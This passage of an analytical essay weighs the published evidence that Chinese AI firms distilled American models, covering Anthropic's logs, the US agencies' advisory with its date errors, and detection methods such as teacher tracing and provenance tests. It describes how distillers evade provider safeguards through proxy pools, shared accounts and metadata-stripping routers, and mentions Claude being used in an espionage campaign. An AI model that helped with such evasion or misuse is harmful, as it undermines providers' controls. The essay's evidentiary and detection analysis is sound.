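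A provider's logs may record what happens inside an accused company if that company uses the provider's model to build its training system. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. It also counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured from Claude. Requests like these could contain file names, training code and the name of the model in training, which might explain how Anthropic could name three versions of Qwen. A few redacted examples would show whether the training claims rest on such material or on inference from the pattern of requests, but Anthropic has not published any.

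The logs can't measure how much the student model improved. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the companies harvested. This makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't show that a particular company filtered the data well, trained on all of it or lacked other ways to reach the same result.

The published evidence also shows little about the role of the state. Anthropic found that one user whose data Moonshot had forwarded was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, but that person was a customer who thought they were using Kimi. The finding raises questions about surveillance, but it is not evidence that the army knew about Moonshot's distillation. The US agencies' claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns needs other evidence.

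### The replies, and what the accusers stand to gain

The accused companies have said little about some of these charges. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter, and Moonshot had not commented when Johnson and Erard wrote about OpenAI's report. Silence is poor evidence of guilt, especially when a company faces possible sanctions and has lawyers to advise it. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

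Independent researchers have also objected to the lack of evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some of them pointed instead to K3's technical innovations. The objection is fair, but the innovations are weak evidence against distillation, because a company can invent a better design and still train the resulting model on someone else's outputs.

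Critics have good reason to ask what the accusers stand to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported export controls on advanced chips. Rapid Chinese progress is awkward for supporters of those controls because it suggests that the controls don't work. In its February report Anthropic argued that the progress owed much to distillation, which would answer that objection. It also argued that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthened the case for controls. Training on millions of answers does need a lot of computing power, although sending the requests does not.

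The accusations also came with requests to lawmakers. In the June letter, Anthropic urged the government to "penalise bad behaviour" and noted that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Export rules at the time did not obviously help. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export controls official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". He thought Anthropic's allegations had given new momentum to proposals such as the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress. OpenAI's February memo also covered matters other than distillation, including how much faster China was adding electricity capacity.

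However, accusing rivals can also work against the accuser's interests. Fortune linked Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and asked whether a leading AI company's advantage was defensible. A company that wants to impress investors gains little by announcing that rivals have copied its product through 151 million exchanges. Alarm about China can also hurt Anthropic, not just its competitors. Two days after Anthropic sent its letter, the Commerce Department restricted its newest models because officials feared that Chinese military intelligence might use them. Anthropic had to switch the models off worldwide until the government lifted the restrictions. The letter may or may not have influenced that decision.

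People who play down distillation also have interests in the matter. Erard reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, described distillation as a kind of competition. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and has itself distilled Chinese models.

Disqualifying victims as sources of evidence would also make no sense, because the provider is usually the only party with complete logs, just as a company with intruders in its network has the best record of what they did. Security firms have long published attributions while selling protection against the groups they describe. Mandiant sold such protection when it accused Unit 61398, and its report was good advertising. The report was still largely persuasive about where the operators were, because it gave readers domain names, login counts and the history of individual operators to examine. Norse had similar commercial incentives when it blamed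 former employees for the attack on Sony, and it was almost certainly wrong.

An accuser's interests are therefore a reason to give less weight to anything readers can't check. In Anthropic's case, that includes the metadata, the counting rule and the basis for the training claims. Anthropic's interests are a much weaker reason to doubt that the requests took place, because cloud platforms, payment companies and other AI providers could contradict Anthropic if it had invented millions of them.

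### The missing indicators

Anthropic had faced complaints about missing evidence before. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Several security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators, such as domain names or samples of malicious code, that potential victims could look for on their systems. Without indicators, outsiders could not protect themselves or test the attribution. Mandiant, by contrast, had released more than 3,000 indicators with its report on APT1.

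By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing indicators for some of its cases. For a network of fake dating apps, it listed domains, an IP address and the technical names of two apps. The chapter on distillation accuses some of China's largest technology companies by name but lists no comparable indicators.

AI companies have defensible reasons for publishing less technical evidence than cybersecurity researchers do. Publishing a domain used by a fake dating app helps every phone company and security team that wants to block it, while a list of distillers' accounts is useful mainly to a few AI providers. One of Alibaba's alleged pools used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary people's home connections, so publishing the addresses could cast suspicion on innocent households. Publishing details of the detection methods would also help distillers avoid them.

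Those reasons don't apply equally to everything Anthropic has withheld. The operators already know which of their accounts Anthropic has closed, much as the GRU knew that the Dutch had caught its officers in The Hague. Without naming anyone, Anthropic could publish daily totals for each campaign, the exact wording of a prompt it now blocks, or the type of metadata that matched Moonshot's staff. Distillers would learn something from each, but probably not much.

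Both companies have shared information privately. OpenAI sent details of the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic has given indicators to other AI companies. Those companies have their own logs and could report their findings separately. In February Anthropic said that industry partners had confirmed its findings "in some cases", but it did not name the partners or the cases. Such partners would have independent data, though they may share Anthropic's interest in the result. If they were looking at the same reseller, their agreement would confirm that the accounts belonged together but not who was paying for them.

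## What evidence has the US government published against Chinese AI companies?

US officials have published very little that would let an outsider check who sent the requests to American models or how the answers were used. Since January 2025, their accusations have grown from a television remark about DeepSeek to a joint advisory that names six companies and dozens of American models. The government could fill some of the gaps in AI companies' evidence. It can intercept messages, recruit informants and compare the records of several providers, and it doesn't sell a rival model.

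### From DeepSeek to the April memorandum

The first accusation came in January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He didn't describe any of it. That April, the House of Representatives' select committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee relied partly on information from OpenAI, so its judgement did not independently confirm OpenAI's complaint.

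On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about AI model distillation, known as NSTM-4. He accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but named no company. He also wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so Kratsios may have been repeating Anthropic's figure.

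The State Department was more specific in private that same month. It told embassies to draw attention to intellectual property theft by Chinese AI companies and named Moonshot among others, according to a diplomatic cable that Reuters reported and Quartz described. Two House committees also opened a joint investigation that covers distillation.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released its preview of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and said that only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine whether the makers of leading Chinese models had stolen American intellectual property (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). In the same interview, according to Asia Times, he said the government was "finding watermarks"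 of American models "on many of the Chinese models".

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text so that it can recognise the text later. Bessent did not name a Chinese model, an American provider or a test, and he may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model that introduces itself as Claude. If he meant a real watermark, researchers could try to check for it once they knew which model and pattern to examine. The three agencies that issued an advisory seven weeks later did not mention watermarks in their summary.

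Kratsios made the direct accusation on 22 July, in a post on X that began "We have information". He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, and that it had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. As CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted, he did not explain how the government had learned this. The phrase "We have information" does not indicate a probability or confidence level, and it could describe evidence as different as an intercepted message between Moonshot's engineers and a phone call from Anthropic.

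Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made similar claims that week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Unless they had each seen different evidence, they were repeating the same accusation.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of that generation of chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios used "likely" when he described the chips' purpose, but he did not qualify his claim about distillation. If Moonshot trained K3 on some of the most powerful chips available, the chips could account for part of the improvement that officials attributed to Claude's answers.

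Moonshot's most detailed denial came a day before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and had improved mainly because of original work on its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He pointed to a new training algorithm, which supposedly gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as older methods get from 40 trillion, and to two changes in how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers.

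Huang was answering a rumour that K3 was merely a distilled model, so the denial mainly concerns the effect claim. To deny the accusation Kratsios made a day later, Moonshot would have to say that it had not used Fable's outputs to train K3.

Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to 李. Ball had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot, and in the same post he attacked it for releasing a model that anyone could download. But Ball, like Huang, was commenting on how much distillation could have achieved, not on whether Moonshot did any.

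Shen reported that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the idea that the company could have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. His objection somewhat weakens the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It does less to weaken the claim that Moonshot used them in a final round of training, especially since Fable was already in use before the government restricted it in June (discussed in Kahn, *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, 16 June 2026).

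On 23 July American and British government testers published an evaluation that found K3 much weaker at hacking than other frontier models. This is weak evidence about where K3 came from, because a distiller interested in ordinary programming or mathematics might not have collected any answers about hacking.

### What the September advisory asserts

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on Chinese distillation. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu) had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. For each company, they also listed American models it had distilled or skills it had targeted. The advisory is much more specific than the April memorandum, but most of the added detail describes what the companies did, and very little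 explains how the agencies know.

The agencies' summary and section on attribution contain all five of the claims that an accusation of distillation can make:

| Claim | What the agencies assert | Likelihood or confidence | Support they offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone extracted billions of tokens | Not stated | A description of proxies, shared subscriptions and other methods |
| Actor | Six named companies did it | Not stated | Details of how some companies organised their access |
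| Training | The outputs trained named models, such as K3 and R1 | Not stated | Lists of teacher models and of the skills involved |
| Effect | Distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development | Not stated | An inference from the campaigns' scale and sophistication |
| State | The Chinese government knew | "Likely" | None |

The agencies give a likelihood only for their claim about the state. They deserve some credit for including it, since they did not need to mention the government and chose a cautious word when they did. But readers may assume that the other four claims, presented without one, are certain. An analyst following the official rules would have given each a likelihood or a confidence level, or explained why it needed neither.

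In the advisory, the agencies ask providers to subtly change their answers when they suspect distillation, without telling the customer. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes this as advice for "high-confidence malicious distillation requests". Here, "high-confidence" refers to the provider's confidence about a particular request. The Next Web objected in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and cannot know it.

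It is also unclear what the agencies think the Chinese government knew. In their summary, they wrote that it was likely aware of extraction that goes back to late 2024. In the section on attribution, they wrote that it likely knew the Chinese AI sector had turned to a "comprehensive distillation strategy". By September 2026 the Chinese government certainly knew of the accusations, because its commerce ministry had replied to them in July. It would be far more significant if the government had known in 2024 that DeepSeek was running a covert campaign, and showing that would require different evidence.

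Even if the Chinese government knew about the distillation, that also would not show that it directed the work. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and that they infer the government's awareness. News reports can easily blur this distinction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing, which is a stronger claim than saying Beijing knew about it.

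The boldest claim is about effect. The agencies reasoned that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the core of the companies' work. However, scale shows how much the companies took, not how much it helped them. Billions of tokens is a small amount beside the data behind a modern model. If one company had collected 10 billion, that would be only 0.05% of the 20 trillion tokens that Huang mentioned:

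$$\frac{10 \times 10^{9}}{20 \times 10^{12}} = 0.0005.$$

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agencies, because developers mostly use such answers late in training, when datasets are much smaller and each example has more effect. A few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal, or they could duplicate what a company had obtained in other ways, and the total alone doesn't show which. Sophisticated evasion shows that a company wanted the answers, but not how much they helped, since it might have wanted them for one narrow skill.

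American officials have also described the effect of distillation in ways that are hard to reconcile. In April Kratsios wrote that distilled models only appear to match American ones and their makers should have little confidence in them. The agencies wrote in September that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. On the day they published, Bessent said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Distillation might well help a company catch up without helping it overtake, but the agencies' summary contains no measurement of either effect.

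The agencies did challenge one number, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3, which they called misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, but many news reports omitted that qualification. The agencies are right that the figure understates what V3 cost, but, as SecureWorld noted, they offered no cost accounting of their own.

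Government advisories can contain more evidence than this. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies, 2026), published a month later, describes a series of intrusions in 58 pages. Ten agencies from seven countries signed it, and defenders could download a file of indicators. Only the three American agencies signed the distillation advisory, which told providers to look for patterns such as new accounts that immediately use all of their allowance. Those patterns may help a provider find distillers, but an outsider cannot use them to confirm that a particular company, such as StepFun, was behind the accounts.

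### Dates and names that do not fit

Readers can check the advisory's timeline against public model release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Models on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
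|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Perhaps | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Yes, just |
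| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

DeepSeek could not have collected answers from the last three models during the period the agencies gave. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December, so "V3" may include versions that came out after Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would explain why the later models are on the list, but not how DeepSeek used them before mid-2025. A drafting error is more likely. Someone may have written "mid-2025" instead of "late 2025", or put a list that covered a longer period under the wrong sentence. The agencies marked the document version 1.0 and could fix this with a short correction in a second version.

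The release dates raise a more important problem for the claim about the original R1. At least nine of the 12 models came out after it. If DeepSeek used listed models to train the versions of V3 and R1 that made it famous, they can only have been OpenAI's, because the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list had not yet been released. The same applies to the $5.6 million, which was the cost of the original V3. A reader who overlooks the release dates could easily conclude from the list that DeepSeek had copied from four American companies to produce its breakthrough.

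Moonshot's list has 18 entries, including GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run under a permissive licence. Distilling it therefore wouldn't normally break an access limit or a ban on building competing models. It may be on the list because Moonshot used it alongside the others, but it doesn't belong in a list of restricted capabilities that Moonshot allegedly extracted.

The list also contains both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same Google model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, with and without "Thinking", which is a setting rather than a separate model. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a strange choice for a company that could use GPT-5.

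MiniMax's entry has a smaller problem. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies probably meant one of the updated versions of M2 that MiniMax published later. The dates in StepFun's entry are more plausible. The agencies gave a period from late 2025 to early 2026, and all the American models they listed were available by then.

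The errors are in the few parts of the advisory that the public can check, so they are a reason to trust the rest somewhat less. They also make it easier for the accused companies to dismiss the whole document. But they don't show that the accusations are false, because a finding can be true even if the advisory gets its date wrong.

### Where the agencies may have got their information

Parts of the advisory closely resemble what companies had already published. According to SecureWorld, the agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, as Anthropic had already reported in February. They also cited industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. To that extent, the advisory and Anthropic's reports are one source, so their agreement doesn't make either more credible.

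The government may also have given information to the companies. In April Kratsios promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies. Suppose the government tells Alder, the invented provider, that a certain proxy service works for Birch. Alder relies on this tip to attribute 300 accounts to Birch, and the government then cites Alder's finding in an advisory. Readers would see two accusers agree, although both accusations depend on the original tip. Analysts call this circular reporting, and an accuser can prevent it by saying which findings came from someone else.

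Other details are harder to trace to Anthropic's published work. StepFun was not among the seven companies that Anthropic accused. SecureWorld reported that the agencies described StepFun's employees as sharing pools of accounts, with software that spread the work evenly across the accounts. The agencies also described central systems that sent each request to whichever provider or route was cheapest and removed identifying metadata. In their summary, they added that companies test the answers to find out whether a provider has started degrading them.

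A single provider would have trouble seeing most of this. Alder's logs include the requests that reach Alder, but not the ones that Birch's software sent to a cheaper competitor, or the rule it used to choose between them. To learn the rule, an investigator would probably need Birch's code or documents, a witness, or intercepted messages. The odd list of Moonshot's models also suggests a source other than a single provider's logs. OpenAI's logs would not record someone running GPT-oss-20b on their own machines, and Google would be unlikely to count one model under two names. The list looks more like a reseller's catalog or the settings of a program that connects to many models.

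This is inference, and each detail could have a more ordinary source. Providers and cloud platforms that compared their logs could see a request fail in one place and appear in another seconds later. A reseller could have handed over its records. A company's internal code can end up in a provider's logs, as SenseTime's allegedly did. The NSA's name on the cover does not show that the advisory contains intercepted communications. It would help if the agencies stated for each company whether their information came from providers, other sources or both, which they could do without identifying the sources.

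Outsiders have since supported one part of the account. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 "transfer stations", the proxy servers that the agencies say Chinese companies use to get around American restrictions. The finding makes the access claim more plausible because it shows that there is a large market for disguised access, but it doesn't show who used the servers or for what.

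The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published later in September added numbers and dates that the agencies had left out. Anthropic's counts covered five of the six companies in the advisory. OpenAI attributed a campaign to people whom The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) called Moonshot "associates". These reports are useful evidence of access and of who was responsible. They would corroborate the agencies' conclusions only if the agencies had reached them without data from Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureWorld's account suggests that the agencies used some.

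### The threat of sanctions and China's replies

After K3's release, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Next Web observed that governments tend to publish advisories of this kind shortly before they start discussing sanctions.

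In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American claims about K3 "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The complaint about evidence was largely fair, because American officials had published almost nothing to support the claims at the time. However, the spokesperson did not specifically deny that Moonshot had sent the requests or trained on the answers.

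The ministry's other arguments are weaker. It said, as Xian did, that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, but the developers could have distilled an older American model. It also said that some Chinese models already lead the world, but a model can outperform the one it was distilled from if its developers have other good data and methods.

The spokesperson then accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models, without naming one or offering evidence. Nvidia reportedly has distilled Chinese models, but they were models that anyone can download. To establish a double standard, the ministry would need to show that an American company used false accounts or broke a Chinese provider's terms, and that American officials excused it.

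In September, Chinese officials rejected the new advisory within a day or so. A commerce ministry spokesperson called it evidence that Washington wanted a monopoly over computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, Chen and Li reported. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies did not respond to The Next Web.

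In the remarks reported by Chen and Li, ABC News and The Next Web, no Chinese official discussed the wrong dates or specifically answered the claim that the government had known. But Liu Wei, a professor in Beijing whom Chen and Li interviewed, complained that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government. The officials may have wanted to give only a general denial. Still, the errors in DeepSeek's list would have been a better argument than most of those they used, because anyone with a list of release dates could have confirmed them.

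## Can the accused model itself show that it was distilled?

A provider's logs don't show what happens to its answers after it sends them. But the accused company usually sells access to its finished model, and sometimes lets anyone download it, so outsiders can look for traces of the provider's model in it. These traces can help show whether the company trained its model on the provider's answers, but not who sent the requests or whether a government knew.

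The methods differ in what an investigator needs and in what a positive result means.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who it is | A chat window | Something in training linked the assistant to another model's name |
| Comparing style | Answers from both models | The two models write alike |
| Source classifier | Thousands of texts from each candidate | The text resembles one candidate's more than the others' |
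| Teacher tracing | Often token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect | Training moved the suspect towards one candidate |
| Provenance test | Answers from the suspect, a possible parent and unrelated models | A company built its model from another model's weights |
| Watermark test | A secret key, and a watermark added before anyone collected the answers | The training data contained the teacher's text |
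| Planted markers | A sealed list of markers sent out in advance | The training data contained particular answers |

### The model that called itself Claude

Two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a user posted a screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude. Even that user advised skepticism, according to 추 (2026), in *Called the 'Second DeepSeek Shock'… China's AI Hit by Identity Controversy*. An earlier Kimi model had also identified itself as Claude. Some of these cases have an innocent explanation. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) explained that Moonshot's API is compatible with Anthropic's, so a customer can connect a tool built for Claude to Kimi by changing one web address. If the tool's standing instructions identify the model as Claude, Kimi may repeat this.

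*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that avoided this problem by giving K3 no standing instructions. On 17 July, K3 identified itself as Claude in four of ten runs and as Kimi in the other six. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. By 20 July, K3 did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 runs, and the researchers suspected that Moonshot had fixed the behaviour on its servers. An investigator who wants to use such behaviour as evidence has to record it quickly or test a downloaded copy that the company can't change. Nobody outside Moonshot had a copy at first, because the company didn't plan to release K3's weights until 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

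Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar test with other models for comparison. The Qwen and GPT models he tested never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each, though most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one wording of the question. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue, it gave labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a specific version of Claude but real Claude models never use to describe themselves.

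The labels help rule out the possibility that the replies came from Claude itself. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, and a forwarded reply would naturally name Claude. Forwarding requests this way would be deceptive, but it wouldn't be distillation. Since Claude doesn't describe itself with these labels, K3 presumably produced them. It could have learned them from saved API records, which include them, or from the many public programs and help pages that mention them.

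Greenblatt considered the results highly suspicious but not definitive proof. He never saw K3 call itself Fable, the model that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling. If the names K3 gave itself came from distillation, they point to an older Claude model.

Models also misname themselves too often for the behaviour to prove much. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of the 102 models tested (37%) identified themselves as a different one. Some of the 38 may have learned from the model they named, so the 37% isn't a false positive rate. But *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, so anyone who treats K3's answers as a confession would have to treat Claude's the same way.

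The same post describes training open models on answers that teacher models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that named a model or an AI company. The students still often began to identify as GPT or Claude. A distiller who deletes the word "Claude" might therefore still end up with a model that calls itself Claude. But Claude's writing might have the same effect if a company accidentally collected it from the web.

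### Comparing how models write

Judged by two writing habits, however, K3 resembles OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of test conversations, Sonnet used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95% of its responses, GPT-5.2 in 92% and Sonnet in none. But Greenblatt found that K3 described its values much as Claude does, although its reasoning looked more like OpenAI's. The result depends on which habits the investigator compares, and the phrases counted in the test conversations were picked by hand.

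A classifier can learn models' distinguishing habits from text alone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The habits are also hard to remove, since accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

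However, the classifier identifies which model wrote a text, and a student model can have a recognisable style of its own whichever model it learned from. In pairwise tests, Sun and colleagues could distinguish DeepSeek's V3 from ChatGPT 97.2% of the time and from Claude 99.6% of the time. Of the four rivals, ChatGPT was the hardest to tell apart from V3, which fits OpenAI's suspicions, but ChatGPT was almost as hard to tell apart from Grok. The classifier also has to choose one of the five models it was trained to recognise, so it would attribute even a human's essay to one of them.

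### Tracing a student to its teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether a student model's writing reveals its teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on answers from one of five teachers, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measuring how similar the texts were worked barely better than guessing, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

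Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers converted sentences into sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition, and trained a classifier on the sequences the teachers used most often. It identified the right teacher for 51–71% of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The true teacher was always among the five candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would name a candidate when none of them was the teacher.

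More accurate tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Let $\ell_M(y)$ be how surprising model $M$ finds a teacher's answer $y$, averaged over the tokens. The score for that teacher is

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier version}}(y) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(y).$$

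Suppose Alder's answers score 2.0 for surprise on Birch's old model and 1.5 on its new one, while a third company's answers go from 2.1 to 1.9. Both scores would fall if Birch's model had simply improved, but Alder's fell by 0.5 and the other company's by only 0.2, which suggests that Birch trained on something closer to Alder's answers. Without the old model for comparison, the test would tend to point to whichever possible teacher writes the most predictable text.

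Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models, kept the 19 whose maths scores had improved, and identified the right teacher for all 19. For seven models trained by other people, they also picked the right teacher, DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. When the researchers had already seen other students of the same teacher and could use them to set the threshold, they detected 13 of the 19 students, and they never accused another candidate when the true teacher was removed from the list. When the teacher was new to them, they wrongly accused another candidate in 5 of 19 cases.

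To test K3 for traces of Fable, investigators would therefore want some models known to have been distilled from Fable, and Anthropic could train these. They would also need Fable's full reasoning. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1's final answers without its reasoning, their success rate fell from 100% to zero. Anthropic has Claude's hidden reasoning and could run the test, but outsiders mostly can't.

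An earlier Kimi model could serve as the reference, but Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was already distilling Claude by February 2026. If the earlier model learned from Claude too, subtracting its score would hide some of the evidence.

This test can also be too sensitive to answer the question people care about, which is how much the model was distilled. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The blogger thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*, but a positive result wouldn't show whether that meant a few dozen answers or several million.

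Chen and Du estimate the false positive rate by training "shadow models", some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers. They measure how well each shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then check which group the suspect resembles. In a small study, this method caught every distilled suspect at a threshold where 2% of independent models should be wrongly flagged. The suspects had about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while K3 has 2.8 trillion, and nobody is likely to train dozens of shadow models that large.

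### What the tests found in DeepSeek's models

Rawat and colleagues also tested models whose teachers are not publicly known. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then looked for a trait of o1, which uses characters outside the basic English set unusually often. They measured how much better a model predicted o1's answers with those characters left in place. Students they had trained on o1's answers scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.937.

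The score is probably weaker evidence against DeepSeek than it looks. It is nearly 13 times that of any known student of o1, so something other than training on o1 probably contributed. One possibility is the reference model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much older and smaller than R1. Three of the nine control models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, also had statistically significant scores, though none was above 0.037.

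When the researchers applied the same method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview came out as the most likely teachers. They called this finding highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version for comparison and had to use GPT-2 XL. But anyone who cites their R1 result against DeepSeek should explain why the GPT-OSS result doesn't count against OpenAI. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which also helped fund the study, so the team had no obvious reason to embarrass the company.

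Their clearest finding about an undisclosed teacher was that DeepSeek-R1 was by far the best match for QwQ-32B, a model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba's November 2024 preview of QwQ but before the full release in March. Alibaba would have broken no rule by distilling R1, since DeepSeek allows it.

### Provenance tests and the Pangu dispute

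A company might also take a model whose weights are public, modify it and claim to have built it from scratch. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to detect this. Testers send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then count how often each of the others predicts the same next token as the suspect. If the possible parent matches the suspect 60% of the time and no control does so more than 40% of the time, the gap is probably too large to be chance.

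The researchers tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80–90% of the related pairs. They warn that two independently developed medical models may agree because they answer the same kinds of questions in the same way. Comparing such models only with general-purpose ones would make an ordinary resemblance look suspicious.

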